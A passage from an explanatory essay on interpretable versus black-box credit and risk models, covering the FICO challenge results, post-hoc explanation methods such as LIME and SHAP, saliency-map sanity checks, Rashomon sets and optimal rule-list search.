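The team's online tool displays a risk of 81.9% for an applicant with these points. The sigmoid of 1.799 is 85.8%, so the tool must subtract something before applying the sigmoid. The formula in the 2018 paper has no intercept for the subscales, but the one Chen and colleagues published in 2021 does. An intercept of about −0.29 accounts for the difference, since σ(1.799 − 0.29) ≈ 0.819. With the same intercept, the published points give the following risks for other applicants.

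| External Risk Estimate | Points | Risk on this subscale |
|---|---|---|
| 63 or less | +1.799 | 82% |
| 64–70 | +1.017 | 67% |
| 71–75 | +0.269 | 49% |
| 76–80 | −0.326 | 35% |
| 81 or more | −1.094 | 20% |
| Missing: no credit record, or nobody investigated | +1.094 | 69% |
| Missing for another reason | 0 | 43% |

Ben can see from the table that raising his estimate from 33 to 60 would change nothing, and that the next threshold is 64. People can also use the table to challenge how the model scores applicants. For example, an applicant without a credit record gets a slightly worse score than one whose record puts the estimate at 64 to 70. That may reflect what happened to such borrowers in the data, but a regulator might still want to ask about it.

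The team illustrates the final step with an example applicant, "Demo 1", whose predicted risk is 95.2%. The delinquency subscale, which covers late payments, adds 1.973 to the weighted sum, and the subscale for length of credit history adds 1.947. The sigmoid reaches 95.2% at about 2.99, so the intercept and the other eight subscales must together add about −0.93. The tool picks the two subscales with the largest contributions and lists the two largest items within each as the main reasons. One reason is that the applicant's accounts are 48 months old or less on average, and another is that they are 69 months old or less. The second is redundant given the first, but both appear because the model counts them as separate steps, and in that respect the list is faithful to the calculation.

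The team also generates shorter summaries. One covers 700 people in the data who had an estimate below 63 and used more than 73% of their revolving credit. The model predicted a high risk for all of them. The team calls this a summary of the model's behaviour and distinguishes it from the calculation, which the user can open and check.

### How accurate was it?

Chen and colleagues compared their model with a range of standard methods. They divided the data into ten parts, trained each method on nine, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had served once as the test. The methods included logistic regression, a single decision tree, random forests, and boosted trees such as XGBoost, which add trees one after another to correct earlier errors. They also included support vector machines, which separate two classes by the widest possible gap, and neural networks of two, four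 and eight layers with sigmoid or ReLU activation functions. The researchers ran most methods twice, once on the original features and once on the step features from Duke's model.

| Method | Accuracy, step features | Accuracy, original features | AUC, step features | AUC, original features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duke's two-layer additive model | 0.738 | – | 0.806 | – |
| Additive model without subscales | 0.736 | – | 0.805 | – |
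| Logistic regression | 0.731 | 0.699 | 0.801 | 0.771 |
| Single decision tree (CART) | 0.712 | 0.702 | 0.771 | 0.757 |
| Random forest | 0.697 | 0.679 | 0.757 | 0.744 |
| Boosted trees | 0.723 | 0.694 | 0.789 | 0.763 |
| XGBoost | 0.732 | 0.709 | 0.800 | 0.782 |
| Support vector machine, linear | 0.720 | 0.700 | 0.795 | 0.771 |
| Support vector machine, curved | 0.727 | 0.697 | 0.799 | 0.760 |
| Neural network, 2 layers, sigmoid | 0.731 | 0.684 | 0.800 | 0.750 |
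| Neural network, 2 layers, ReLU | 0.717 | 0.687 | 0.784 | 0.764 |
| Neural network, 4 layers, sigmoid | 0.727 | 0.687 | 0.796 | 0.752 |
| Neural network, 4 layers, ReLU | 0.710 | 0.694 | 0.775 | 0.764 |
| Neural network, 8 layers, sigmoid | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.792 | 0.750 |
| Neural network, 8 layers, ReLU | 0.705 | 0.699 | 0.767 | 0.764 |
| Rule sets (the method behind IBM's entry) | 0.711 | – | 0.621 | – |

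Duke's model has the highest figures, but its lead over the best black boxes is small. It is only 0.006 ahead of XGBoost in accuracy, which typically varied by about 0.02 from one test part to another. The interpretable model therefore seems to have done as well as the black boxes, which is enough for Rudin and Radin's argument.

Data preparation mattered more than the choice of method. Every method that ran on both versions of the data did better with the step features, and the two-layer sigmoid network gained almost five percentage points. So the team's work on the thresholds helped the competing methods too. The subscales are meant to make the model easier to read, and they made almost no difference to accuracy, as the second row shows.

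The random forest scored below the single decision tree, although combining many trees normally helps, so better settings might have raised its score. The AUC of 0.621 for rule sets also looks wrong. If each tie counts as half a correct pair, a model that only outputs yes or no has an AUC within about 0.02 of its accuracy when the data are split this evenly. Chen and colleagues presumably ranked the applicants or treated ties differently.

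The Duke researchers who ran this comparison also designed the model that did best in it. IBM's account is a useful check because IBM had no stake in Duke's model and also reported a best accuracy of around 74%.

### What one set of loan data can show

Rudin calls it a myth that there is *necessarily* a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. A single counterexample can refute a claim of necessity, and the contest provided one. It was fairly strong because FICO chose the data and Duke's model had to obey monotonicity constraints that most of its competitors did not.

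But the entry that won the main prize was less accurate. Two percentage points on 10,459 applications would be about 200 more wrong predictions. IBM's model fits in two lines, whereas Duke's takes up a web page with ten pop-up windows. The contest therefore does not support the claim that black boxes predict better, but it does suggest a trade-off between accuracy and brevity among models that people can follow.

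One data set also can't show how often black boxes have no advantage. The Duke team said it had expected none here because each of the 23 features already meant something, and most methods perform almost equally well on such data. A single pixel in an X-ray has no such meaning, so a method that can build its own features might have an advantage there. In a post about its research, FICO says that a model can predict very well without being opaque, but it claims this only for credit scoring.

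The applicants were also unusual. Chen and colleagues assume that someone had already screened them as likely to default, using a rule that was not included with the data, which would explain why about half of them defaulted. Screening removes the easy cases, and if chance events such as illness or a lost job determine many of the remaining outcomes, all methods will face the same limit on accuracy. The differences between methods might be larger or smaller among ordinary applicants.

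Finally, both interpretable entries depend on the External Risk Estimate, which was calculated before the contest began, and neither shows how. The estimate appears in both of IBM's rules and is the only feature in one of the Duke model's subscales. Ben can see that an estimate of 33 gives him 1.799 points, but he can't learn from either model why his estimate is 33. To dispute it, he also needs the formula used to calculate it.

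## Why is an explanation added afterwards not enough?

The Duke and IBM teams could show applicants the calculation itself because they built models that people can follow. A bank that keeps its neural network has to use a second program to explain to Ben why it refused him. Rudin thinks the explanations these programs produce are too unreliable for high-stakes decisions. Some of her reasons are stronger than others, and some apply only to certain kinds of explanation.

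### How four common methods work

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) imitates the black box in the neighbourhood of a single case. For Ben, the program does the following:

1. It makes thousands of altered copies of his application by adding random noise to the features.
2. It runs the black box on each copy and records the score.
3. It gives more weight to the copies that most resemble his real application.
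4. It fits a short linear formula to the scores, and the coefficients of that formula are the explanation.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, write the last step as a search for the formula g that minimises

Σ π(x′) · [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g)

Here f(x′) is the black box's score for the copy x′, π(x′) is the weight of that copy, and Ω(g) is a penalty that grows with the number of features in the formula. LIME's formula can therefore have large errors far from Ben's case, and some error close to it because the penalty favors short formulas.

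SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides a prediction among the features, using a game-theory rule for sharing a joint gain. Suppose the network uses only two features, the missed payment and the new job. SHAP hides a feature by replacing its value with values from other applicants and averaging the network's predictions.

| What the network knows about Ben | Average predicted risk |
|---|---|
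| Neither fact | 30% |
| New job only | 35% |
| Missed payment only | 50% |
| Both facts | 75% |

Adding the missed payment first raises the risk by 20 points, from 30% to 50%. Adding it after the new job raises the risk by 40 points, from 35% to 75%. SHAP takes the average, 30 points, as the missed payment's contribution. The same calculation gives the new job (5 + 25)/2 = 15 points. The two contributions add up to 45 points, exactly the difference between Ben's risk and the average. The 23 features in FICO's data would give over eight million combinations of included and omitted facts, so programs usually test a sample.

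*Saliency maps* are used mostly for images. The simplest kind colours each pixel by how much a tiny change in it would alter the network's score for a label such as "husky". Grad-CAM, a popular variant, measures the effect of changes in a late layer of the network instead of in the pixels, which gives a coarser map. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it works back through the network, which gives a sharper map.

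A *counterfactual explanation* names a change that would have reversed the decision. The program searches for the application most similar to Ben's that the black box accepts, and reports how the two differ. Rudin notes that such a change is sufficient but not necessary, since other changes might also have worked.

### What 90% agreement means for one applicant

Some explanations are simpler models that imitate the black box on all cases. Suppose the bank has one that gives the same answer as its network for 90% of applicants. Rudin argues that if a tenth of the explanations are wrong and nobody knows which, people cannot trust any of them, or the black box itself.

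An imitation that agrees with the network 90% of the time can be wrong much more often for the people who most need an explanation, those who were refused. Suppose the network refuses 200 of 1,000 applicants. A model that accepts everyone would already agree with it 80% of the time. The bank's imitation disagrees with the network on 100 applicants, and all 100 could be among the 200 refused. Half of those refused would then have an explanation that implies they should have got the loan.

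But the bank can find these 100 people by running both models on everyone and comparing the answers. It could then withhold the explanation or refer those cases to a loan officer. If disagreement about the answer is the only problem, Rudin's conclusion that nobody can trust any of the explanations is too strong.

An explanation that gives the right answer for the wrong reason is a harder problem, because comparing answers will not reveal it. SHAP's contributions, for example, always add up to the black box's exact prediction for the person concerned. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, warn against testing SHAP by these totals, since made-up contributions with the same totals would do equally well. If the program had told Ben that the missed payment added 5 points and the job 40, the total would still have been right.

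### Race in the regression but perhaps not in the score

Rudin's main example of a right answer for the wrong reason is ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS. By her account, ProPublica fitted a linear model to the COMPAS scores, found that this model depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS itself of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race except through its correlation with age and criminal history.

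Suppose a secret score gives 10 points to anyone under 25 and 4 points to everyone else. It does not use race. An analyst fits a linear formula to the scores of four people from two groups.

| Age | Group | Secret score | Analyst's formula: 13 − 0.3 × age, plus 3 for group A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | A | 10 | 13 − 6 + 3 = 10 |
| 40 | A | 4 | 13 − 12 + 3 = 4 |
| 30 | B | 4 | 13 − 9 = 4 |
| 30 | B | 4 | 13 − 9 = 4 |

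The formula reproduces every score, but it adds 3 points for belonging to group A. It does this because a straight line can't match the sudden drop at 25, and group membership happens to make up the difference. With thousands of people the fit would not be perfect, but the error could arise in the same way.

This doesn't prove that COMPAS ignores race. Rudin says only that it is "entirely possible", and nobody outside the company can check while the formula stays secret. The regression is still useful, because people may object to a score that treats two groups differently whichever features are responsible, and a regression can help measure the difference. Rudin proposes calling such results "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. That seems right, because ProPublica's regression was evidence about who got which scores but only weak evidence about how COMPAS computed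 them.

Explanations in fluent prose can have a similar fault. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) tested a language model that described how other models used tabular data. The researchers then retrained those models without the feature the language model would most have expected to matter. The faithfulness of its descriptions fell from 0.74 to 0.60, where a random explanation would score 0.5, but their fluency stayed at 0.99. A system that checked each claim against the model being described before writing it down scored 0.70 for faithfulness before the change and 0.71 after, so checking seems to help.

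### The husky and the flute

An explanation can also be accurate but leave out what the reader wanted to know. Rudin shows a photograph of a husky with two saliency maps, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps look nearly the same. They show which parts of the image the network used, but not how it used them. She adds that papers usually print only the map for the correct label, which hides the problem.

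A single photograph is only an illustration, and a low-stakes one, as Rudin says herself. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran two systematic tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced the learned weights of trained image networks with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, until nothing the network had learned was left. In the second, they shuffled the labels in the training data and trained a network until it had memorised over 95% of them. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images. In both tests, they compared the resulting network's saliency maps with those of the properly trained network. A method that explains what a network has learned should give very different maps for the two networks.

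Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed the test. Guided backpropagation, alone or combined with Grad-CAM, failed because its maps barely changed when the researchers randomised the weights. Two other methods gave mixed results. The signs of their pixel values soon lost any correlation with the originals, but the maps still looked right, and the bird in the photograph was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no training data and no network, and its output looked very similar to some of the maps. A radiologist who judged a map by whether it outlined the right organ could therefore be seeing little more than the edges in the image.

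Researchers have since disputed how much these tests prove. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the weight test depend on the task. When images contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation passed too. Researchers still use the tests. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applied them to a new type of image classifier. Passing them is best treated as a minimum requirement. Grad-CAM passes, but a map that changes with the model's weights may still not explain why the model labeled the animal a husky and not a flute.

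Explanations of tabular models also leave things out. In the SHAP example, the new job alone adds 5 points of risk and the missed payment alone adds 20. Having both adds another 20. SHAP splits those last 20 points equally between the two facts and reports 15 for the new job and 30 for the missed payment, so Ben can't tell from these numbers that the combination mattered.

### Facts the model lacks and changes Ben could make

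A loan officer may know something that is not in the data, for example, that Ben missed the payment because he was in hospital. Rudin argues that a black box makes it hard to decide how much such a fact should count. With the points table, the officer can take off the 3 points for the missed payment. SHAP's figure of 30 is harder to use because it is an average of 20 and 40, and removing the missed payment from Ben's case would take away 40.

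The owner of a black box can answer part of this objection by publishing a list of its inputs. Judges would then know, for instance, that COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the crime. Even an interpretable model has no number for a fact that was never in its data, so judges can only weigh that fact by comparing it with the ones the model includes.

Rudin argues that the smallest change that would reverse a decision is not always the easiest one for the applicant to make. This is an objection to counterfactual explanations, which some people see as a way to give applicants useful information while keeping the model secret. One applicant might find it easier to cut her debt by $5,000 and save more, another to find a job that pays $500 more a week. To recommend the easier change, the bank would need to know how hard each one would be for the applicant, and she may not know herself until she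 tries.

The points table shows Ben options that an explanation added afterwards could leave out. He has 4 points and needs 2 or fewer. He qualifies once the missed payment is more than a year old, which takes away 3 points. He also qualifies if he completes a year in his job and saves three months' income, which together take away 2. A program that looks for the fewest changes would report only the missed payment, and Ben can do nothing about that except wait. A better program could list several options, which would answer much of this objection. But with the table, Ben can work out all the options himself, including combinations that nobody at the bank thought of.

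### Two models to check

An explanation is usually itself a model, and Rudin points out that anyone looking for a fault has to examine both the explanation and the black box. The work multiplies if the bank uses several explanation methods. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used such tools at work. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

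To measure the disagreement, Krishna and colleagues trained a neural network on seven facts about each defendant in ProPublica's COMPAS data and explained its predictions with six methods. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement tended to be stronger on German credit data with 20 features. On images, however, LIME and SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The team also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 25 researchers and engineers and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

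Two explanation methods can disagree and both be correct. LIME in its basic form estimates how much the risk would change if a feature went up. SHAP gives a feature's contribution relative to the average applicant. If debt raises the risk and Ben owes less than average, LIME gives debt a positive number and SHAP gives it a negative one. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, trained a model on 20 features of pure noise. SHAP identified the features the model relied on, while a method that measures how much each feature helps on new data correctly showed that none of them helped. They advise analysts to decide what they want to know before choosing a method.

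An analyst who follows this advice still needs to check whether the chosen explanation is accurate, and the measures for doing so also conflict. One measure removes the features that an explanation ranks highest and records how far the prediction falls, while another keeps only those features and records how much of the prediction remains. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists both among several non-equivalent measures of faithfulness, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that two such measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Selbæk and Hammer tested five established measures by deliberately damaging explanations and checking whether each measure scored the intact version better. Two measures nearly always did. A third, called infidelity, was reliable when the damage was heavy random noise,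 but when the researchers shuffled an explanation's values, it scored the intact version better only 35% of the time. The last two measures favor explanations that concentrate on few features, and they scored the intact version better only about a third of the time, which is worse than chance.

Small decisions about how data is prepared can also change an explanation. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) trained a model on US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000, then rounded people's ages into three, five or ten bands without retraining it. In the coarsest version of one scheme, everyone from 44 to 90 counted as 67. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of the 120 people in the test. Yet in every version, the contribution SHAP assigned to age changed more than it did between repeated runs on the original ages, and for 45% to 94%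 of people it changed a lot although the predicted class stayed the same. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP from one run to the next. However, the order of the features hardly changed, and Patel points out that the model received different ages, so there was some reason for SHAP's values to change. An applicant told only which factor ranked first would have noticed little, but a figure such as "your age added 12 points" depends partly on how somebody rounded the ages.

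*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training black-box models so that the explanations produced by different methods agree. Analysts would then not have to choose between methods, but two explanations can agree and both be wrong.

The owner of a biased model can also manipulate its explanations to make it look harmless. LIME and SHAP test a model on artificial cases that often look unlike any real applicant, and Slack and colleagues showed that an owner can exploit this difference. They built models that decided purely by race, using data about defendants and communities, and purely by gender, using data about loan applicants. LIME and SHAP did not flag race or gender as important for any of the test cases. A regulator who compared the decisions on real cases instead of relying on the explanations would have seen at once that they followed race or gender exactly, but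 a bank that wanted to hide a bias would no doubt choose a less obvious one. Publishing a points table leaves much less room for this kind of concealment.

### Can an explanation stand in for the model?

The best evidence on the other side comes from Selbæk and Hammer. They reasoned that if an explanation describes how a model uses its features, one should be able to rebuild the model's predictions from it. They averaged SHAP's contributions for many training cases into one curve per feature, then predicted new cases by adding up the values read from the curves. They fitted only the overall level, so a good prediction had to come from the explanation. They did the same with LIME and with *partial dependence*, which sets a feature to the same value in many records, averages the model's predictions, and repeats this for other values.

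The study covered 13 real data sets and four kinds of black box: random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines. Fidelity here is the share of the variation in the black box's output that the rebuilt predictor reproduces. The AUC figures can only come from the eight data sets with yes-or-no outcomes.

| Predictor | AUC | Fidelity to the black box |
|---|---|---|
| Black boxes (average) | 0.917 | – |
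| Additive model fitted directly to the data | 0.900 | – |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 | 0.798 |
| Rebuilt from partial dependence | 0.890 | 0.702 |
| Linear model on the raw features | 0.883 | – |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 | 0.540 |

LIME does poorly partly because its curves are too flat. When the researchers rescaled each curve to fit, its fidelity rose to 0.762.

They discuss Rudin's argument and write that their results "lean the other way". The black boxes predicted better than the additive model, and the SHAP curves conveyed almost as much about the outcome as the additive model. An organisation could therefore keep the more accurate black box and lose little of what an interpretable model would have shown. They add that this does not settle the debate, because a fidelity figure does not measure whether people can audit a decision, contest it or find out how to change it.

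But their results also support the conclusion that the explanation leaves out exactly the part of the black box that makes it more accurate. They attribute the black boxes' lead of 0.017 over the additive model to interactions between features, which no sum of separate curves can show. They also say that explaining a complex model through separate curves loses the same information as fitting an additive model in the first place. A bank that is content with what the curves show could therefore use the additive model, which scored slightly higher than the SHAP curves and whose workings people can check. If the bank wants the extra 0.017, some applicants will get a different decision because of interactions that the curves do not show.

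The study also tested curves averaged over many people, whereas Ben needs an explanation of his own case. A curve for job length could be right on average and still miss that his new job counted for more because of the missed payment. Selbæk and Hammer prove that partial dependence gives the best additive summary when the features are independent, but credit features rarely are. For example, people with an old first account also tend to have a high average account age. Rescaling the partial dependence curves improved their fidelity to a neural network by 59% in artificial data with a correlation of 0.85 between features, so the original curves were badly off. The gain was at most 2.4% when the correlation was 0.3.

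The choice of data limits the result further. Of the eight yes-or-no data sets, three are medical, two concern wine, and the others concern spam, speech sounds, and the biodegradability of chemicals. None concerns credit or crime, because the researchers dropped a credit data set in which most columns had only two possible values.

### Must every explanation be wrong?

An explanation can leave things out without being false. For example, "The network would have accepted you without the missed payment" describes only a tiny part of the network, but the bank can check whether it is true by running the network again without the missed payment. Rudin writes that explanations "must be wrong", because one that matched the black box completely would be the model, and nobody would need the original. Taken literally, this claim is too strong, because her argument shows only that explanations must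 be incomplete.

Rudin gives an example of this herself. In it, a model has hundreds of rules and refuses a loan if any one of them applies. If one rule refuses applicants who have both a recent late payment and a high share of late accounts, the bank can show just that rule to an applicant who meets it. The rule is a complete and correct reason for the refusal, even though it leaves out nearly the whole model. The Duke team's summary of 700 high-risk borrowers in the FICO data also left out most of the model, and nobody would call it wrong for that reason.

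A more useful standard allows omissions as long as they are stated. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts an explanation of a model as faithful if it predicts, within a stated tolerance, what happens under specified changes to the input. An explanation can meet that standard without being a copy of the model. A bank that promises "90% agreement" has not met it, because it has not said which changes the explanation covers or how large the errors may be for any one person.

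The remaining part of Rudin's argument is about who can check an explanation. The applicant with the single rule can look it up in the published model and see that it would have been enough to refuse her. Ben has only the bank's statement that his missed payment added 30 points. To check it, he would need to run the network on altered versions of his application and know which artificial applicants the program had used for comparison. A regulator with full access could do that, but Ben doesn't have that access.

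## Why would an accurate model with visible workings exist, and how is it found?

Ben would not have to rely on the bank's explanation if the bank used a model simple enough to publish, but that model would also have to predict well. The Duke and IBM teams found such models for FICO's loan data. Rudin expects them to exist in many other fields. She argues that data about people usually allow a great many good models, and that one of them is probably simple enough for people to follow.

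### How many models are about as good as the best?

Let F be all the models an analyst is willing to consider, and let L(f) be the share of training cases that model f gets wrong. If f* is the model in F with the fewest errors, the Rashomon set with margin θ is

R(θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

If the best model is wrong on 26% of cases and θ is 0.01, the set contains every model that is wrong on 27% or fewer. Breiman took the name from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which four people give different accounts of the same crime.

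Analysts have good reason to allow a margin, because a test on a limited number of cases can only estimate a model's accuracy. Suppose a model is right about 73.8% of all applicants, and a bank tests it on 1,000 of them. The standard deviation of its score is √(0.738 × 0.262 / 1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points. In 95% of such tests, the score will fall within 1.96 × 1.4 ≈ 2.7 points of 73.8%, or between 71.1% and 76.5%. The bank can compare two models more precisely if it tests both on the same 1,000 cases, because only the cases on which they disagree affect the difference between their scores. If they disagree on 100 cases, chance alone will often produce a gap of one point, but seldom more than two.

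A difference in accuracy too small for the bank to detect can still matter. A lender with a million applicants would make 10,000 more mistakes with a model that was one percentage point less accurate, even if the lender could not detect the difference in a test on 1,000 cases.

Models with similar accuracy can work very differently. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) took four models from the FICO comparison, all between 72% and 74% accurate, and shuffled the values of one feature at a time among the applicants. If a model relies heavily on a feature, shuffling it should make the predictions much worse. The table shows how much the shuffling raised each model's loss, a measure of its error.

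| Model | External Risk Estimate | Credit inquiries in the last six months | Revolving credit in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 18% | 1% | 3% |
| Support vector machine, curved | 15% | 1% | 12% |
| Logistic regression | 2% | 2% | 23% |
| Duke's two-layer additive model | 1% | 8% | 0% |

Logistic regression relies most on the share of their revolving credit that people use, but that share makes no difference to Duke's model. Duke's model has a separate subscale for the External Risk Estimate, but shuffling the estimate hardly affects the model, so the final step presumably gives that subscale little weight. An analyst who had seen only the boosted trees might have concluded that default can't be predicted well without the estimate.

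### From many good models to a simple one

A large number of good models doesn't guarantee that any of them is simple. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, worked out conditions under which some of them must be. They consider a large class of complex models that contains a smaller class of simple ones. For example, the class of all linear formulas contains the class of short points tables. Their main theorem has two conditions:

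- *Closeness.* For every complex model in the Rashomon set, there is a simple model whose outputs differ from it by no more than a small distance δ.
- *Smoothness.* A small change in a model's outputs causes only a small change in its loss, at most K times as large.

Together, these mean that a simple model close to a good complex one has a loss at most K × δ higher than the complex model's. Suppose the best complex model has a loss of 0.200, the margin is 0.010, K is 1 and δ is 0.005. The simple model near it then has a loss of at most 0.205, within the limit of 0.200 + 0.010 = 0.210.

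We can find a minimum number of simple models by filling the Rashomon set with as many non-overlapping balls of radius δ as will fit. Each ball is centred on a good model and therefore contains a simple one, so the set contains at least as many simple models as balls. A larger set has room for more balls, but few will fit if the good models are all near-copies of one another, no matter how many there are. Rudin's argument therefore depends on the set being varied as well as large.

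The same paper gives a second argument, which treats the simple models as a random sample of the complex ones. If there are 100,000 complex models, of which 1% are good and 526 are simple, the chance that none of the simple ones is good is about 0.99⁵²⁶, or 0.5%. Semenova, Rudin and Parr admit that this is artificial, since nobody chooses simple models at random. But it shows that even a fairly small share of good models can make it likely that at least one simple model is good, if the simple models are spread evenly among the complex ones.

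The theorem is proved, but its conditions do not always hold. Suppose people default whenever an odd number of 20 yes-or-no facts are true of them, and each fact is equally likely to be true or false, independently of the others. A model that ignores even one of the facts can do no better than guessing, and a decision tree that uses them all needs 2²⁰ leaves, or about a million, so no short model is close to the right one. Smoothness can also fail if the analyst only counts errors, because a tiny change in an applicant's score can move it across the cut-off.

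Rudin and colleagues consider closeness a reasonable assumption for tabular data. They point out that any set of boosted trees is equivalent to a single deeper tree, and that shallow trees can approximate deep ones. But the equivalent tree may be far too big to read, and how well a small tree can approximate it depends on the data. For FICO's data, a tree with seven leaves reached about 72% accuracy on both training and test cases.

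Semenova and colleagues conjecture that real data usually meet conditions like these, and they looked for evidence in 38 public data sets. They estimated the share of all decision trees seven levels deep that came within five points of the lowest error achieved by any of five standard algorithms. Even in the data sets where this share, called the *Rashomon ratio*, was largest, it was only about one tree in 10³⁹ or 10⁴⁰. Good trees can therefore be numerous and still be almost impossible to find by random search.

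In the data sets with the largest ratios, the five algorithms were within about five points of one another in accuracy and did about as well on new cases as on the training data. The simpler methods, logistic regression and single decision trees, performed about as well as random forests and boosted trees. This supports the conjecture, but five points is a wide margin for a high-stakes decision, since it could mean 50 more mistakes per 1,000 people. The result also suggests an easy first check. An analyst can run several standard algorithms, and if they all do about equally well, an interpretable model is probably worth searching for.

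### Why noisy outcomes help simple models

Outcomes are noisy when the available facts do not fully determine them. Whether a released prisoner is arrested again may depend on whether he finds a job, which nobody knows on the day of his release. Clerical errors in the data are also noise.

Noise in the outcomes brings models' error rates closer together. Suppose one model is wrong about 10% of people and another about 15%, and then a random fifth of the outcomes flip. The better model is then wrong about 0.10 × 0.8 + 0.90 × 0.2 = 26% of people, and the other about 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 29%, so the gap shrinks from five points to three. In general, if a random share ρ of the outcomes flip, every gap shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ρ, so more models fall within any fixed margin of the best.

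If the noise comes from chance events in people's lives, the better model's advantage really is only three points. But if clerks recorded some outcomes wrongly, the better model is still five points more accurate about what happened, and its advantage only looks smaller when measured against the records. Noisy records are therefore a poor reason to settle for a simple model.

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, describe a longer route from noise to simple models, which includes the analyst's own choices:

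1. Noise makes a model's errors vary more from one sample of people to another. They prove this for several kinds of noise in the outcomes.
2. Results on training data therefore become a less reliable guide to new cases. They support this with a mathematical bound that contains the variance from step 1.
3. Analysts notice the problem when they test on held-out data, and switch to simpler models. In a simulation on four data sets, the best depth for a decision tree fell as the researchers flipped more outcomes.
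4. In the simpler class, a larger share of the models is close to the best one. They prove this for decision trees under certain assumptions about the features and leaves, and measured the same pattern across 19 data sets.

Step 4 alone is weak evidence of accuracy, because it compares each model only with the best in its own class. If all simple models were equally bad, every one of them would count as close to the best. The claim that simple models match complex ones depends on step 3, where the analyst found that the simpler class does at least as well on held-out data. No theorem guarantees this result, so the analyst has to test for it on each data set.

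The researchers also flipped up to 25% of the outcomes in 12 data sets and counted all the good small trees. On average, the number of these trees grew as they added this noise. They acknowledge that the support for a link between noise and large Rashomon sets comes more from experiments than from tight theoretical bounds.

### Equally good models can treat Ben differently

Noise also makes it easier for good models to disagree about the same person. In the 2023 paper, Semenova and colleagues prove an upper limit on the average disagreement between the different sets of predictions that models in the Rashomon set make. If the best model's error is e, the limit is

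2(e + θ)(1 − e − θ) + 2θ

If the best model has an error of 26.2% and the margin is one point, two such sets of predictions may differ on up to 42% of people on average. If the best model is wrong on 2% of people, the limit is 8%. Actual disagreement may be far below the limit, but the limit is highest for noisy data, where Rudin's argument for simple models is strongest.

This weakens one of the benefits of transparency. The points table correctly shows Ben why this bank refused him, including that his missed payment counted against him. But the equally accurate debt rule would have accepted him, so he can't tell from the table whether he is a bad risk.

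Rudin sees the variety mainly as an advantage, because it lets people choose a model for reasons other than accuracy. A court could choose the one with the most equal error rates across groups, and a bank could choose one in which an extra year in a job never counts against anyone. A dishonest lender could use the same freedom to pick a model that refuses the people it doesn't want as customers. Even if that model is visible, outsiders can't see which models the lender rejected unless it publishes those too.

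### Putting a price on complexity

Even if a good simple model exists, it may be hard to find. Older programs for building decision trees, such as C4.5 and CART, add one condition at a time, choosing whichever helps most at that moment, and later remove conditions that seem useless. Rudin says that such a program may use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate. It can also miss a pair of facts that are informative only in combination.

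Newer methods search for the best model as a whole. They look for the f that minimises

(number of training errors / n) + λ × size(f)

where n is the number of training cases and the size of f is, for example, its number of rules. The number λ is the price of one more rule. With λ = 0.01 and 1,000 cases, each rule costs as much as 10 errors, so an extra rule has to remove at least 10 errors to be worth adding. The figures below are made up.

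| Rules | Errors among 1,000 people | Error rate + 0.01 × rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 450 | 0.450 |
| 1 | 390 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 355 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 340 | **0.370** |
| 4 | 332 | 0.372 |
| 5 | 327 | 0.377 |

The third rule removes 15 errors, enough to justify its penalty, but the fourth removes only eight, so the program returns three rules. Someone has to choose λ, and a bank that sets it at 0.005 gets a fourth rule and eight fewer errors on the training data. That improvement may not carry over to new applicants, so the bank should compare several values of λ on data it has held back from training.

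A search that is certain to find the best model also lets the analyst know that no other model of that form and size fits the training data better. If a tree from CART predicts badly, the analyst can't tell whether all small trees would do badly or CART missed a good one. For a given data set, such a search can therefore test Rudin's expectation more directly than the theorems can.

### How CORELS searches, and its three rules

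CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists) applies this objective to *rule lists*, in which the first rule that fits a person decides the prediction. With 100 possible conditions, there are about 6 × 10¹⁹ ways to choose and order ten of them, so the program can't try them all. It avoids most of the work by proving that whole groups of lists can't contain the best one. The objective makes several such proofs possible:

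- Suppose the best list so far has a value of 0.370, and the program is considering lists that start with a certain pair of rules. The two rules already get 360 people wrong. Later rules can't correct this, since the first rule that fits is final. Every list that starts with this pair therefore has a value of at least 0.360 + 0.020 = 0.380. The program can discard them all, which removes about 6 × 10¹⁵ ten-rule lists in one step.
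- A list of 37 rules costs 0.370 before it has made a single error, so the program never needs to look at lists that long.
- A rule that decides the prediction for fewer than ten people can't remove ten errors, so it can't be worth its price.

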